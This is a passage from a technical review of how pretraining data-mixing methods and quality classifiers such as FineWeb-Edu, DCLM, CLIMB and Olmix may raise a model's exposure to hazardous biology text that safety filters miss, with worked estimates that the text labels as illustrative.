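Wettig and colleagues warn that these predictions are sensitive to noise and may not carry over to other model sizes. On 50 held-out topic mixtures, the regression's predictions had a rank correlation with the small models' actual results of 0.89 for MMLU and 0.94 for HellaSwag. The shift toward technical text is still probably real, because the format weights, which come from a separate set of 512 models, also increased the share of academic writing about sixfold when the target was MMLU.

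The gains were modest. In models of 1.4 billion parameters, the MMLU topic mixture raised MMLU scores from 30.3% to 32.3%, and combining it with the format mixture gave 33.2%. HellaSwag scores fell from 57.5% to 52.7% under the topic mixture alone. Scores on an easy set of school science questions rose by eight points. Mixing also improved scores when a quality classifier had already selected the training data.

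Suppose, using the miss rates invented earlier, that one token in 10,000 is hazardous in science pages that passed the filter, and one in a million elsewhere. A run of a trillion tokens would then include about 5.1 million hazardous tokens at the corpus proportions, 3.3 million with the HellaSwag mixture and 27 million with the MMLU mixture. The MMLU mixture has about eight times as many as the HellaSwag mixture solely because the target benchmark is different, since the filter, the corpus and the optimizer are the same.

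### Where the exam meets the hazard

A small part of MMLU is close to the subject of weapons. O'Brien and colleagues had to account for this when they tested whether their biothreat filter had left ordinary biology knowledge intact. They used MMLU's high-school and college biology questions but left out virology and medical genomics, because those subjects overlap heavily with the biology part of WMDP. To measure general knowledge outside the filter's subject, they dropped all four subjects and kept the other 53.

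*ICCU* (2026) does not make this separation. It presents a method of unlearning, which suppresses hazardous knowledge in a model that has already learned it. The evaluation uses WMDP, which has 1,273 biology questions, to measure success and all 57 MMLU subjects to detect collateral damage. A lost virology answer on MMLU therefore counts as damage, even if the method was meant to remove that knowledge. A developer who tunes a data mixture to the full MMLU has the reverse problem, because better virology answers raise the score being optimized.

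The two tests also measure the same kind of ability. In *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, Paquin (2026) analysed how 1,000 open-weight models answered MMLU's 14,042 test questions and concluded that the total score mostly reflects recall of facts. WMDP is largely a test of factual recall as well. An optimizer aimed at the MMLU score should therefore tend to favour text dense with facts. However, Paquin also found that rankings on the MMLU total follow accuracy in the non-science subjects more closely than accuracy in the sciences, so a better total needn't mean much more knowledge of science.

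*FUSE* (2026) describes WMDP as extending MMLU's multiple-choice format to hazardous content. A shared format can make scores on the two benchmarks rise together for reasons unrelated to biology. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer gets 46% on WMDP's biology questions, so they also tested their models on a subset of 868 questions that other models could not guess from the answer choices alone.

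In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) examined whether, across 26 chat models, those with higher general scores also scored higher on hazardous knowledge. They combined 12 general benchmarks, including MMLU and a medical licensing exam, into one capability score, using the weighted sum that varied most across the models. They then computed its rank correlation with scores on various safety benchmarks, reversed where needed so that higher always meant safer. For weaponization risk, they reported a significant negative correlation in July 2024, meaning that more capable models tended to know more of the hazardous material.

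That correlation between MMLU and WMDP scores is a weak guide to data mixing. The models ranged from half a billion parameters to well over a hundred billion, and a bigger model trained on more text will learn more of everything. A mixture optimizer holds size and compute fixed and changes only the proportions of the data. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models also lost most of their WMDP biology knowledge while their general scores barely moved. Neither Liu's team nor Wettig's tested what happens to WMDP scores when an optimizer raises MMLU.

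### The compensation argument

So far the exam target raises exposure simply because it favours science. A more pointed worry is that the optimizer would react to the filter itself and partly repair the damage. The argument has four premises:

1. The filter removes some text that would have helped with questions in the target.
2. Proxy models trained on the filtered corpus therefore do worse on those questions, by enough for the regression to register.
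3. Some of the surviving text, either near-miss documents or misses, can make up part of the loss.
4. The optimizer can give that text more weight without paying too much for it elsewhere.

If all four premises hold, a mixture optimized after filtering will give more weight to text near the hazard than one optimized before filtering. To test this directly, one would run RegMix on the full corpus and on the filtered one, with the same target, and compare the weights. Neither Liu and colleagues nor Wettig and colleagues used a hazard filter, so for now one has to judge the prediction by its premises.

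The first is plausible for virology. O'Brien and colleagues excluded virology and medical genomics from their general scores, so the small effect they report on those scores does not count against it. Anthropic's finding that MMLU as a whole did not drop significantly after CBRN filtering is somewhat better evidence against it, but a loss in two subjects could go unnoticed in an average over 57.

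This dilution is the main problem with the second premise. If every subject counts equally, virology and medical genomics make up 2/57 of MMLU, or 3.5%. A filter that lowered the model's scores on both by ten points would lower the total by only 0.35 points. Liu and colleagues found a standard deviation of 0.2 to 0.4 points when they repeated their MMLU measurement over five runs. Loss on the correct answer is a smoother measure than accuracy, and using 512 models averages out some of the noise, so the regression might still detect the effect. But a proxy of 50 million parameters learns hardly any virology even without a filter, so filtering can lower its performance only slightly. Wettig and colleagues also took their target questions from MMLU's training set and give no breakdown by subject, so the virology share of their target may differ from 1/57.

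The third premise depends on whether the removed text and the surviving text are substitutes or complements. Two explanations of the same idea are substitutes, so removing one makes the other more valuable. An introduction and the advanced material that builds on it are complements, so removing one can make the other less useful for the exam. Biology has plenty of both, and the compensation argument holds only if substitutes dominate.

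Granting that, one can estimate the size of the effect. Suppose the loss on a subject is

ℓ = A(kw)^(−α)

where w is the weight of science text, k is the share of that text which helps with the subject, and A and α are constants. The benefit of a little more science text is then

−dℓ/dw = αA k^(−α) w^(−α−1)

If the filter removes half of the helpful text, k halves and the benefit grows by a factor of 2^α, which is about 1.23 for an assumed α of 0.3. Suppose also that 19 of MMLU's 57 subjects benefit equally from science text and that the filter affects two of them. Then the total benefit of extra science text rises by 2.4%. If the value of other topics stays the same, the best weight for science rises from 26.3% to about 26.8%.

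The half-point increase is small next to the 22 points that the MMLU target adds with or without a filter. WebOrganizer's cap would have limited even that increase, since 6.5 times the corpus share is about 26.7%. These numbers are invented, but they would have to be quite different for compensation to be the larger effect, as they could be with a narrower exam. If the target were a biomedical test and the filter affected every subject that science text helps with, the same formula would raise the science weight by about 17%.

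The fourth premise is also doubtful because WebOrganizer has only 24 topics, so its optimizer cannot raise the weight of technical biology alone. It must raise all of Science & Technology, including engineering and mathematics pages that don't help with a virology question, and take the tokens from topics that help with other parts of the exam. Coarse domains therefore weaken any response to the filter. They also increase exposure to hazardous text for unrelated reasons. A technical biology document that the filter missed gets more than six times the exposure, partly because physics and mathematics pages in the same domain help with physics and mathematics questions.

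## Quality classifiers that favour educational text: FineWeb-Edu and DCLM

WebOrganizer's optimizer can't single out technical biology, but a quality classifier can, because it scores each document individually. Keeping only the best-scoring documents changes both how much of each topic is in the training data and which documents on that topic remain. The two classifiers with the most published evidence, FineWeb-Edu's and DCLM's, date from 2024.

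### How the two classifiers work

In *The FineWeb Datasets*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) started from FineWeb, 15 trillion tokens of web text, and kept the 1.3 trillion that looked most educational. They had Llama-3-70B-Instruct, a large language model from Meta, rate 460,000 pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. To score the rest of FineWeb, they trained a much smaller model to imitate those ratings. It consists of an existing embedding model, which turns a page into a list of numbers, and a linear regression, which turns those numbers into a score.

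Under the rating prompt, a page earns points one at a time. It earns the third if it is coherent and introduces key concepts from school curricula, and the fourth if it resembles a textbook chapter that schoolchildren could follow. Penedo and colleagues aimed the prompt at school level so that the large model would not favour highly technical pages such as arXiv abstracts.

This should hold back technical biology, but it seems to have done so only partly. FineWeb-Edu keeps pages that score at least 3, and under the prompt a page can score 3 even if it covers concepts too complex for schoolchildren. Models trained on FineWeb-Edu also predicted advanced text better than models trained on ordinary FineWeb. Their perplexity (lower is better) was 23.4 compared with 32.3 on arXiv papers, and 10.2 compared with 12.7 on Wikipedia's biology articles, but it was slightly worse on Wikipedia's articles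 about human medicine, at 13.4 compared with 12.0.

The team tried several cut-offs and settled on 3 as the best compromise between scores on knowledge tests and scores on other benchmarks such as HellaSwag. In models of 1.7 billion parameters, FineWeb-Edu raised MMLU scores from 33% to 37%, and scores on ARC, a set of school science questions, from 46% to 57%.

For DCLM, Li and colleagues used a cruder tool called fastText, which judges a document by its words and pairs of adjacent words. They trained it on about 400,000 documents, half of them examples of good text and half random web pages. The good examples came from OpenHermes 2.5, a set of instructions and answers, and from popular posts on a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms. Wettig and colleagues describe these examples as mostly GPT-4 conversations. DCLM keeps the top-scoring 10% of documents.

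Models of seven billion parameters scored 35.7 on DCLM's 22-task average when the classifier's good examples were Wikipedia articles, compared with 41.0 for the final choice of examples. Loosening the threshold from the top 10% to the top 20% lowered MMLU from 29.2% to 24.2%. Li and colleagues did not study safety or toxicity filtering, and suggest both as future work.

Newer open datasets use similar classifiers but sort documents into finer grades. *Olmo 3* also uses fastText, to sort the documents in each topic into 20 quality tiers. *daVinci-LLM* (2026) takes most of its general web text from Nemotron-CC, an NVIDIA corpus that uses an ensemble of classifiers to sort documents into five tiers by educational value and informativeness. For its bilingual models, *Gaperon* (2025) trained a classifier on a large model's ratings of low, medium or high quality, and used it both to filter documents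 and to weight them. One criterion was factual accuracy, which would also make a hazardous document useful.

### What they do to topics and formats

Wettig and colleagues ran both 2024 classifiers on their 200-billion-token corpus and kept the 30 billion tokens that each scored highest. Neither classifier uses topic labels, but each changes the topic shares. Wettig and colleagues call the result an implicit domain mixture. The table gives each topic's share in percent, with the change relative to the corpus in brackets.

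| Topic | Corpus | FineWeb-Edu | DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | 2.3 | 9.0 (×4.0) | 3.2 (×1.4) |
| Science & Technology | 4.1 | 15.8 (×3.8) | 8.4 (×2.0) |
| Health | 6.5 | 14.3 (×2.2) | 7.6 (×1.2) |
| Religion | 4.8 | 8.1 (×1.7) | 5.7 (×1.2) |
| Education & Jobs | 5.5 | 8.7 (×1.6) | 3.5 (×0.6) |
| Software Development | 2.2 | 3.6 (×1.6) | 4.8 (×2.2) |
| Industrial | 1.7 | 2.4 (×1.4) | 0.8 (×0.5) |
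| Literature | 4.9 | 5.9 (×1.2) | 7.7 (×1.6) |
| Politics | 7.9 | 8.5 (×1.1) | 12.4 (×1.6) |
| Art & Design | 2.4 | 2.3 (×0.9) | 1.4 (×0.6) |
| Crime & Law | 3.1 | 2.2 (×0.7) | 3.3 (×1.1) |
| Software | 2.7 | 2.0 (×0.7) | 2.3 (×0.8) |
| Transportation | 2.7 | 1.7 (×0.6) | 1.8 (×0.6) |
| Finance & Business | 7.5 | 3.7 (×0.5) | 5.9 (×0.8) |
| Home & Hobbies | 5.9 | 3.0 (×0.5) | 2.4 (×0.4) |
| Hardware | 2.1 | 1.0 (×0.5) | 1.7 (×0.8) |
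| Food & Dining | 3.6 | 1.4 (×0.4) | 2.2 (×0.6) |
| Travel | 3.3 | 1.3 (×0.4) | 1.2 (×0.4) |
| Social Life | 4.8 | 1.3 (×0.3) | 4.4 (×0.9) |
| Entertainment | 8.1 | 1.6 (×0.2) | 8.8 (×1.1) |
| Sports & Fitness | 7.3 | 1.5 (×0.2) | 3.8 (×0.5) |
| Games | 3.0 | 0.6 (×0.2) | 4.7 (×1.5) |
| Fashion & Beauty | 2.4 | 0.3 (×0.1) | 0.7 (×0.3) |
| Adult | 1.1 | 0.0 (×0.0) | 1.3 (×1.2) |

Both classifiers raise the shares of health, science and technology, history and politics, although FineWeb-Edu barely changes politics and DCLM barely changes health. FineWeb-Edu shifts the topic mix much more, nearly quadrupling the share of science and technology and more than doubling that of health, the two topics that contain technical biology. It also removes almost all adult content, while DCLM slightly increases its share, so developers can't assume that a quality classifier will remove unwanted text.

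The formats differ in a way that fits how the teams built the classifiers. These are the formats with some of the largest shifts:

| Format | Corpus | FineWeb-Edu | DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge Article | 3.6 | 15.2 (×4.2) | 6.9 (×1.9) |
| Academic Writing | 2.7 | 9.7 (×3.6) | 4.9 (×1.8) |
| Nonfiction Writing | 6.6 | 13.7 (×2.1) | 11.0 (×1.7) |
| Tutorial | 3.6 | 6.7 (×1.9) | 5.1 (×1.4) |
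| Q&A Forum | 0.8 | 1.2 (×1.5) | 2.6 (×3.2) |
| Creative Writing | 1.9 | 1.3 (×0.7) | 5.4 (×2.9) |
| Audio Transcript | 2.5 | 1.7 (×0.7) | 5.1 (×2.0) |
| Comment Section | 8.3 | 4.4 (×0.5) | 12.4 (×1.5) |
| Personal Blog | 22.9 | 16.2 (×0.7) | 26.0 (×1.1) |
| News Article | 9.0 | 6.7 (×0.7) | 3.9 (×0.4) |
| Product Page | 11.5 | 4.1 (×0.4) | 2.8 (×0.2) |

FineWeb-Edu favours reference works and academic writing. DCLM favours those too, along with question-and-answer forums and comment sections, as one might expect from a classifier trained on chat answers and Reddit posts.

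Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, saw the effect of such a shift when testing whether filtering could keep medical knowledge out of a model. They needed an unfiltered model that had some medical knowledge, but in early experiments even models with 1.8 billion parameters did poorly on the relevant benchmarks after training on ordinary FineWeb. They switched to FineWeb-Edu to give the models enough biomedical text. They don't report scores for the early models, so the size of the effect is unknown. Still, a developer who made the same switch just to improve MMLU would probably strengthen the model's biomedical knowledge without changing the hazard filter.

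### Selection within a domain

To measure how much of the benefit comes from the mixture alone, Wettig and colleagues matched the topic and format shares of the data each classifier selected, but chose documents at random within each topic-format combination. They then trained models of about 1.4 billion parameters on these samples.

| Training data | MMLU | Average of nine tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Corpus as it stood | 30.3 | 51.6 |
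| FineWeb-Edu's shares, random documents | 33.2 | 53.8 |
| FineWeb-Edu's own selection | 34.3 | 54.2 |
| DCLM's shares, random documents | 32.0 | 52.8 |
| DCLM's own selection | 33.4 | 55.1 |

FineWeb-Edu's topic and format shares alone recover 73% of its MMLU gain and 84% of its average gain, while DCLM's recover 56% and 35%. The rest of each gain comes from choosing particular documents within a topic and format. These percentages are ratios of small differences, and RegMix's developers found noise of 0.2 to 0.4 points in MMLU scores. Noise may therefore explain the gap between 73% and 56%, but it is less likely to explain the gap between 84% and 35%.

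Wettig and colleagues suggest that the remainder reflects features their labels don't capture, such as misspellings and factual errors. It could also reflect differences between narrower topics, since a classifier that scored biology above engineering would change the balance within Science & Technology without changing that category's overall share.

The benchmark gains understate how much selection happens within domains. On held-out pages from the original corpus, perplexity was 12.1 for the model trained on the corpus as it stood, 12.9 for the one trained on FineWeb-Edu's domain shares, and 14.7 for the one trained on its actual selection. The domain shares explain 84% of the average benchmark gain but only about 31% of the rise in perplexity. For DCLM, they explain about 21% of the rise in perplexity. The documents that the classifiers pick within a domain must be quite unlike its typical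 pages, even where picking them adds little to the benchmark scores. Hazard exposure depends on which documents the classifier picks, whether or not they improve the scores.

Selection lift measures this for the documents that the hazard filter missed. If s is a document's quality score and t is the cut-off, the lift in domain i is

λᵢ = P(s ≥ t | missed hazardous document in i) / P(s ≥ t | any document in i)

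The lift is probably above 1 if the missed documents are mostly well-written technical articles, and below 1 if they are mostly rambling forum posts. A model would also learn more from a clear article than from a rambling post with the same hazardous content.

A document's style can affect whether a quality classifier accepts it, even when the content is poor. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, reformatted documents to look like Wikipedia articles. For about 7% of the documents they evaluated, FineWeb-Edu's classifier would have rejected the original but accepted the reformatted version.

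The lift has a ceiling because a classifier can at most keep every missed document. In Wettig and colleagues' experiment, FineWeb-Edu kept about 4.7 billion of the corpus's 8.2 billion science tokens, or 58%, so its lift for science could be at most about 1.7. DCLM kept only 31%, so its lift could be as high as about 3.3. The more of a topic a classifier keeps, the lower this ceiling is. The combined effect of favouring a topic and favouring missed documents within it has the same ceiling for both classifiers, about 6.7, because each reduces 200 billion tokens to 30 billion.

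The miss rates invented earlier give an idea of the range. At the corpus's own proportions, they put about 5.1 million hazardous tokens into a run of a trillion. With the classifiers' topic shares, and a lift of 1 outside science, the totals would be:

| Invented lift for science | FineWeb-Edu | DCLM |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no missed document kept) | 0.8 million | 0.9 million |
| 1 (missed documents score like the rest) | 16.6 million | 9.3 million |
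| Highest possible (1.7 or 3.3) | 28 million | 28 million |

The same classifier could cut exposure by more than 80% or raise it more than fivefold, depending on how the missed documents score. At a lift of 1, FineWeb-Edu is worse than DCLM because it favours science more, but exposure could exceed expectations by more with DCLM.

The ceiling no longer applies once developers repeat or rewrite the best documents. Olmo 3 includes some of its top-scoring pages seven times. For *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA applied five rephrasing prompts to web pages in the second-highest quality tier and produced 2.1 trillion new tokens. A hazardous document in that tier could reappear in five wordings, and a search for copies might not connect them to the original. After training had begun, NVIDIA also found that its classifiers had given high scores to some uninformative translated pages, including advertisements.

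Rewriting could also make documents safer. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) reports that rephrasing and adding context significantly reduced the harmful content in each part of its data. But the researchers measured this partly by searching for a list of harmful phrases, so some of the drop may reflect only a change in wording.

Selection can also become stricter in the final stage of training. Li and colleagues tightened the quality threshold for the last few hundred billion tokens when they trained their largest model. The tighter threshold raises the maximum possible lift during that stage.

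### Quality scores and hazard labels

Researchers could measure the quality scores of hazardous documents that filters miss, but no published study appears to report how often a CBRN hazard classifier flags documents at each quality score. The closest evidence is about toxicity, meaning abusive, hateful or obscene text.

Developers have long combined filters for quality and toxicity. C4, an early web corpus, excludes any page that contains a word from a list of bad words. For GPT-3, OpenAI selected web pages with a classifier trained on Wikipedia, books and pages that Reddit users had linked to. Such a classifier might also remove toxic text, since insults rarely appear in encyclopedias.

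*What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025) tested this with a classifier based on OpenWebText, an open imitation of that Reddit-linked collection. The classifier kept 55% of all sentences and 69.3% of those that other methods had flagged as harmful, so a harmful sentence was about 1.26 times as likely as an average one to survive. This is a small positive lift, but it was measured for a different kind of harm and an older kind of quality classifier.

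FineWeb-Edu's filtering seems to shift the data away from abusive text. Penedo and colleagues tested their models on text from nine online communities associated with misogyny, and FineWeb-Edu raised perplexity on all nine. It also raised perplexity on ordinary Reddit posts, so the most likely reason is that the classifier gives informal writing low scores. FineWeb-Edu lowered perplexity on biology articles and research papers. A fall in toxicity therefore would not show that the corpus had become safer in every respect, because the filtering also shifts it toward technical text.

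Toxicity depends mostly on tone and intent, so it is a poor guide to whether a document contains hazardous technical information. A dangerous technical document can be polite, accurate and written for a legitimate purpose. The classifier in *Towards Safer Pretraining* (2025) distinguishes text about a harmful topic from toxic text. This distinction is sensible for hate speech, where a developer wants to keep a historian's account and remove the abuse itself. It can fail for weapons-relevant knowledge, because a neutral explanation may be what a hazard filter is meant to remove.

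Some developers now score educational value and toxicity separately. *Raising Bars, Not Parameters* (2026) describes using a large model to rate 320,000 documents for a Hindi corpus, with independent scores for educational usefulness and toxicity. *Building High-Quality Datasets for Portuguese LLMs* (2025) describes classifiers for educational, toxic and STEM (science, technology, engineering and mathematics) content. A well-written hazardous article would probably get a high educational score and a low toxicity score, and so pass both tests. If the developer also favoured high STEM scores, the article would be even more likely to end up in the training data.

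A general safety classifier doesn't solve the problem either. The one in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* flagged 4.7% of the unique documents in its corpus as harmful. When Claude Opus 4.6 rechecked 975 documents with the most severe score, it judged 61% benign. Typical mistakes included source code and safety data sheets, which explain how to handle chemicals safely. If such a classifier flagged more documents at higher quality scores, the reason might only be that good technical writing contains more technical vocabulary.

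Even an accurate hazard classifier's flags would not reveal the lift, because the lift concerns the documents that the filter misses. These documents may also be unusual. For instance, a filter that relies on a list of technical terms may tend to miss plain-language explanations. FineWeb-Edu's school-level prompt favours such explanations, but they may contain less dangerous detail.

To estimate the lift, a developer would have to sample documents that passed the hazard filter and label them with a slower, more accurate method to find the hazardous ones it missed. The developer would then compare the share of missed documents that clear the quality cut-off with the share of the rest that do. At a miss rate of one in 10,000, the developer would have to label about a million documents to find a hundred missed ones. A developer who filters after quality selection, as O'Brien and colleagues did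 with DCLM's data, can measure the miss rate on the selected documents and doesn't need to estimate the lift separately.

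## CLIMB and Olmix: searching unlabelled clusters and re-optimizing as data changes

In *CLIMB*, Diao, Yang and colleagues at NVIDIA (2025) used an algorithm to group documents by similarity, then searched for the best weights for the groups. These groups have no labels, unlike the Pile's domains, which its creators named, or WebOrganizer's topics, which come from a fixed list.

### How CLIMB builds and weights its clusters

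CLIMB first runs every document through an embedding model, which gives documents on similar subjects similar lists of numbers. It then works as follows:

1. Sort the documents into 1,000 clusters with k-means, an algorithm that puts each document in the cluster with the nearest centre.
2. Score the clusters with small quality classifiers and drop the weak ones, which leaves 240.
3. Merge clusters whose centres are close together, which leaves 16.
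4. Draw 64 random mixtures, train a proxy model on each, and fit a predictor of the score from the weights, as RegMix does.
5. Rank untried mixtures with the predictor, train proxies on 32 drawn from the top of the ranking, and refit the predictor on all the results. Repeat with 16 more.
6. Choose the mixture that the final predictor rates highest.

RegMix trains only one round of proxy models. CLIMB's later rounds concentrate on mixtures that already look promising, so it finds better mixtures with the same total number of runs.

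The 16 clusters came from the highest-quality part of Nemotron-CC. Diao and colleagues added five existing collections, including FineWeb-Edu and two sets of academic text, and treated each as a separate cluster. This brought the total to 21 clusters and about 800 billion tokens. Their models had trained on 10 trillion tokens before the search began, and they trained on 40 billion more using the learned mixture. The main results therefore come from training that is closer to annealing than to pretraining from scratch.

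CLIMB's search targeted performance on PIQA, ARC-Easy and HellaSwag, three tests of common sense and school science. One-billion-parameter models trained on its mixture averaged 60.4% on six benchmarks, compared with 59.4% for RegMix, 59.2% for DoReMi and 57.9% for equal weights. A 950-million-parameter model trained on 400 billion tokens of the same mixture averaged 53.5% on 12 benchmarks, two percentage points above Meta's slightly larger Llama-3.2.

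### Which clusters gained weight

Four clusters received most of the weight in the general search. Two were FineWeb-Edu and Cosmopedia (a collection of model-written textbooks and articles). The other two were cluster 8 (biology, genetics, astronomy and climate science) and cluster 9 (earth and space science). Their weights rose to 0.13 and 0.18 in the last round, although none of the three target tests is a biology exam.

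The team also ran separate searches for three subject areas of MMLU. When the target was science, technology, engineering and mathematics, cluster 8, which contains biology, got 61% of the mixture, about 13 times an equal share (under 5%). Cluster 7 (physics and materials) got 36%, leaving 3% for the other 19 clusters. RegMix's MMLU mixture gave only 26% to all of science and technology.

Some of this lopsidedness is by design, because Diao and colleagues sampled mixtures in which most weights are near zero. The reported benefit was also small, with a 350-million-parameter model scoring 28.7% on the science subjects, not far above chance. The mixture found for social sciences did better. A one-billion-parameter model trained on it scored 41.8%, compared with 36.7% for equal weights.

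A cluster's similarity to the exam was a poor predictor of its weight. Cluster 7 was the most similar to the science questions, but cluster 8 got more weight. Cluster 7 was also among the most heavily weighted clusters when the target was the humanities, which is hard to explain from its label.

### What a developer can still inspect

A reader can look up the weight DoReMi gave PubMed Central. Finding the weight CLIMB gave virology is harder, because nobody assigned the subject to a cluster and no cluster is labelled virology. It could be in cluster 1 (public health and medical innovation), 4 (diseases and their prevention), 8, 10 (symptoms and treatment) or 16 (which includes vaccination and agriculture), or spread over all five.

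GPT-4o wrote these labels after the clustering, naming four to seven topics for each cluster from 100 random documents. Diao and colleagues present them only as an aid to understanding. The labels can be incomplete. The one for the FineWeb-Edu cluster lists history, culture, economy, energy, market and policy, but omits science, technology and health, which made up about 30% of the text that FineWeb-Edu's classifier kept from Wettig and colleagues' corpus.

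A random sample of 100 documents is enough to identify a cluster's main subjects, but it will often miss rare ones. If virology made up 1% of a cluster, the sample would include no virology 37% of the time. If one document in 10,000 were hazardous, the sample would include no hazardous documents 99% of the time.

Labelling the 240 small clusters before merging them would be more informative, because a narrow subject is more likely to dominate a small cluster. The number of clusters also had little effect on performance. When Diao and colleagues varied the initial clusters from 48 to 2,000 and the final ones from 15 to 30, the benchmark average stayed between 59.9% and 60.6%. A developer could therefore choose the clusters that are easiest to interpret. But this also means the boundaries are somewhat arbitrary, and a different setting could move virology into a cluster with a very different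 weight.

The most useful check doesn't need names at all. A developer can run the hazard classifier before removing anything and record how much of each cluster it flags. If it flags a share f of the documents, with precision P and recall R, the share that is hazardous and missed is roughly

r ≈ f · P · (1 − R) / R

If the classifier described earlier, with 98% recall and 44% precision, flagged 1% of the documents in a cluster, about one document in 11,000 would be a hazardous document that the classifier missed. Multiplying each cluster's estimate by its weight gives a rough hazard exposure, even if nobody knows what the cluster is about. But precision is lower where hazards are rare, and recall may be worse on unusual kinds of document, so one would have to measure both in the clusters that matter most.

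*QuaDMix* (2025) describes a method that makes even this harder, because it searches for the best quality and diversity settings together, in a space of more than 200 dimensions. The mixture weights and the selection lift in the exposure formula change at the same time, so a table of weights would give only part of the information needed to calculate exposure. The researchers searched by trying random settings and regard the best ones they found as a local optimum. Another run might find quite different settings with a similar score.

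### Olmix's limit on repetition

A weight of 61% can also require more tokens than a cluster contains. In a run of 400 billion tokens, 244 billion would come from one cluster. CLIMB's 16 web clusters average about 31 billion tokens at most, so the run would go through a cluster of average size about eight times. Diao and colleagues used their subject-area mixtures only in shorter runs, but their search does not prevent such repetition.

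*Olmix*, the method behind Olmo 3's mixture, adds a limit. It chooses the weights w that minimize

(1/n) Σ f̂ⱼ(w) + λ · KL(w ‖ w₀), subject to wᵢ ≤ kNᵢ / T for every domain i

f̂ⱼ is the predicted loss on task j, and n is the number of tasks. The second term penalizes distance from w₀, the domains' natural shares of the corpus. Nᵢ is the number of tokens in domain i, T is the length of the training run, and k is the most times a domain may repeat on average.

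With the repetition limit set to k = 4, a one-billion-parameter model trained on the resulting mixture had an average loss of 0.765 bits per byte on the correct answers. Limiting repetition only in the proxy runs gave a loss of 0.775, and one domain repeated five times. Applying the limit in the final step as well therefore did not increase the loss in this test. It did change the mixture a great deal. As the team relaxed k, software development gained weight and literature lost it.

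If selection within each domain is random, the limit also caps total hazardous exposure at k times the number of hazardous tokens left in the filtered pool, whatever weights the optimizer chooses. But k limits only a domain's average repetition. Olmo 3 repeats top-scoring documents most, so a high-scoring hazardous document that the filter missed could be repeated more than k times while its domain stayed within the limit.

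The limit on a domain's weight also falls when a filter removes text from the domain. If a filter removes a fifth of a domain already at its limit, the limit falls by a fifth, so the remaining documents repeat no more than before. In a domain below its limit, the remaining documents can still repeat more, as they would under DoReMi's fixed weights.

The team also fit a separate regression for each task, because this gave better mixtures than one regression on the average (0.765 compared with 0.774, where lower is better). This bears on the argument that an optimizer compensates for filtered text, because a drop in performance confined to virology questions would be easier to detect in its own regression, although it would still count for only a small part of the total. Each regression's coefficients also indicate which domains reduce the loss on that task.

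### Whether a filter update triggers a new search

Developers keep changing their data while they work on a model. Olmix lists four kinds of change: adding domains, removing them, splitting them, and revising their contents. Searching from scratch after each change takes a lot of compute, so Olmix reuses the old mixture where it can. It freezes the ratios among the unaffected domains, treats them as a single domain, and searches only for that domain's weight and the weights of the affected domains.

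Suppose three domains have weights of 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5, and the developer adds a fourth. If the new search gives the original three a combined weight of 0.4 and the new domain 0.6, the final weights are 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6.

The team tested this on a corpus that grew from 24 domains to 64 over five updates. Searching from scratch after each update took 832 proxy runs and improved the average loss by 12.2% over the corpus's natural proportions. Reuse took 216 runs and improved it by 11.6%. Also recomputing some of the unaffected domains took 272 runs and improved it by 12.0%.

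In these terms, a stricter hazard filter revises every domain from which it removes a document. Taken literally, that would mean a new search over nearly the whole corpus. Olmix recommends at least 3(m + 1) proxy runs for m domains, or 195 runs for 64 domains. If only one domain counts as revised and the other 63 are treated as a single block, the same rule gives nine runs. Most developers would probably search again only for domains that lost a noticeable share of their text, and many wouldn't search at all after a small update.

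The team's analysis of when reuse works supports that choice as far as performance goes. Under its assumptions, the performance lost by reusing ratios is at most

C · κ · ‖old ratios − ideal ratios‖

where C is a constant and κ, the coupling, is large when the frozen and recomputed domains affect the same tasks. In the team's example, adding a large code collection changed the best weight for web pages about software development, because both help with coding tasks. Recomputing the weight of those pages as well improved the result.

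The same remedy could work against a hazard filter. Suppose a filter removes part of an archive of biology papers. Web pages on biology are strongly coupled to the archive because they help with many of the same exam questions, and they also include many of the near-miss documents. A developer who follows the advice on coupling would recompute the weight of these pages too, which lets the optimizer replace the lost papers with them. Full reuse would keep the ratios among the web topics fixed, so science pages could gain weight only if sports and travel pages did too. Full reuse also takes less compute and, in this case, is probably safer.

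### What mixture papers measure

The evaluations in these papers measure abilities that developers want a model to have. Olmix's 52 tasks cover mathematics, code and commonsense questions. Diao and colleagues do not report measuring hazardous content, and the prompt used for their quality classifiers covers writing quality, advertising, informational value and educational value. *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar search over more than 50 groups of datasets, with large gains on the targeted abilities, particularly coding and mathematics.

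One reason for the gap may be that researchers see mixing as neutral if the data is already public. *Learning Task Mixtures from Task Affinities* (2025), a paper on fine-tuning, marks a checklist question about safeguards as not applicable because it uses existing public datasets and models. That is a reasonable answer to a question about releasing risky material, but it leaves out the possibility that training on existing data in new proportions produces a model with different knowledge.

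Even if a paper reported hazard exposure, that figure would not reflect the effect of loss weights, which set how strongly errors in each domain change the model. In *Beyond Data Schedule*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on 26.25 billion tokens of general knowledge and 3.75 billion of mathematics. Doubling the weight of mathematics in the training loss, without changing the data, raised scores on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics problems, from 27.7% to 38.6%, and MMLU scores from 31.4% to 32.3%.

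The order of the data mattered more. Models trained on mathematics first and general knowledge second scored 0.8% on GSM8K, while models trained in the opposite order scored 36.6%. If hazardous knowledge behaves similarly, a missed document would matter much more in the annealing stage than at the start of pretraining. The researchers' main evaluation covers general knowledge, mathematics and code, so it doesn't show whether hazardous knowledge follows the same pattern. A developer who relies on token counts should at least check that nobody has changed the loss weights or the order of the data since the last audit.

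### AI agents that write the selection rule

NVIDIA's team also published ClimbMix, a 400-billion-token dataset mixed in proportions found with CLIMB. Anyone who trains on it adopts those proportions, and a hazard filter added later runs on data that is already mixed.

*AutoData* (Meng, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents could select training data from ClimbMix. The agents, based on GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, wrote programs that chose 2.6% of its 553 million documents. After each attempt, the system trained 125-million-parameter proxy models on a sample of the chosen documents and gave the agent a score to improve on, either loss on held-out ClimbMix text or average accuracy on 22 benchmarks. The agents wrote 1,200 programs in total.

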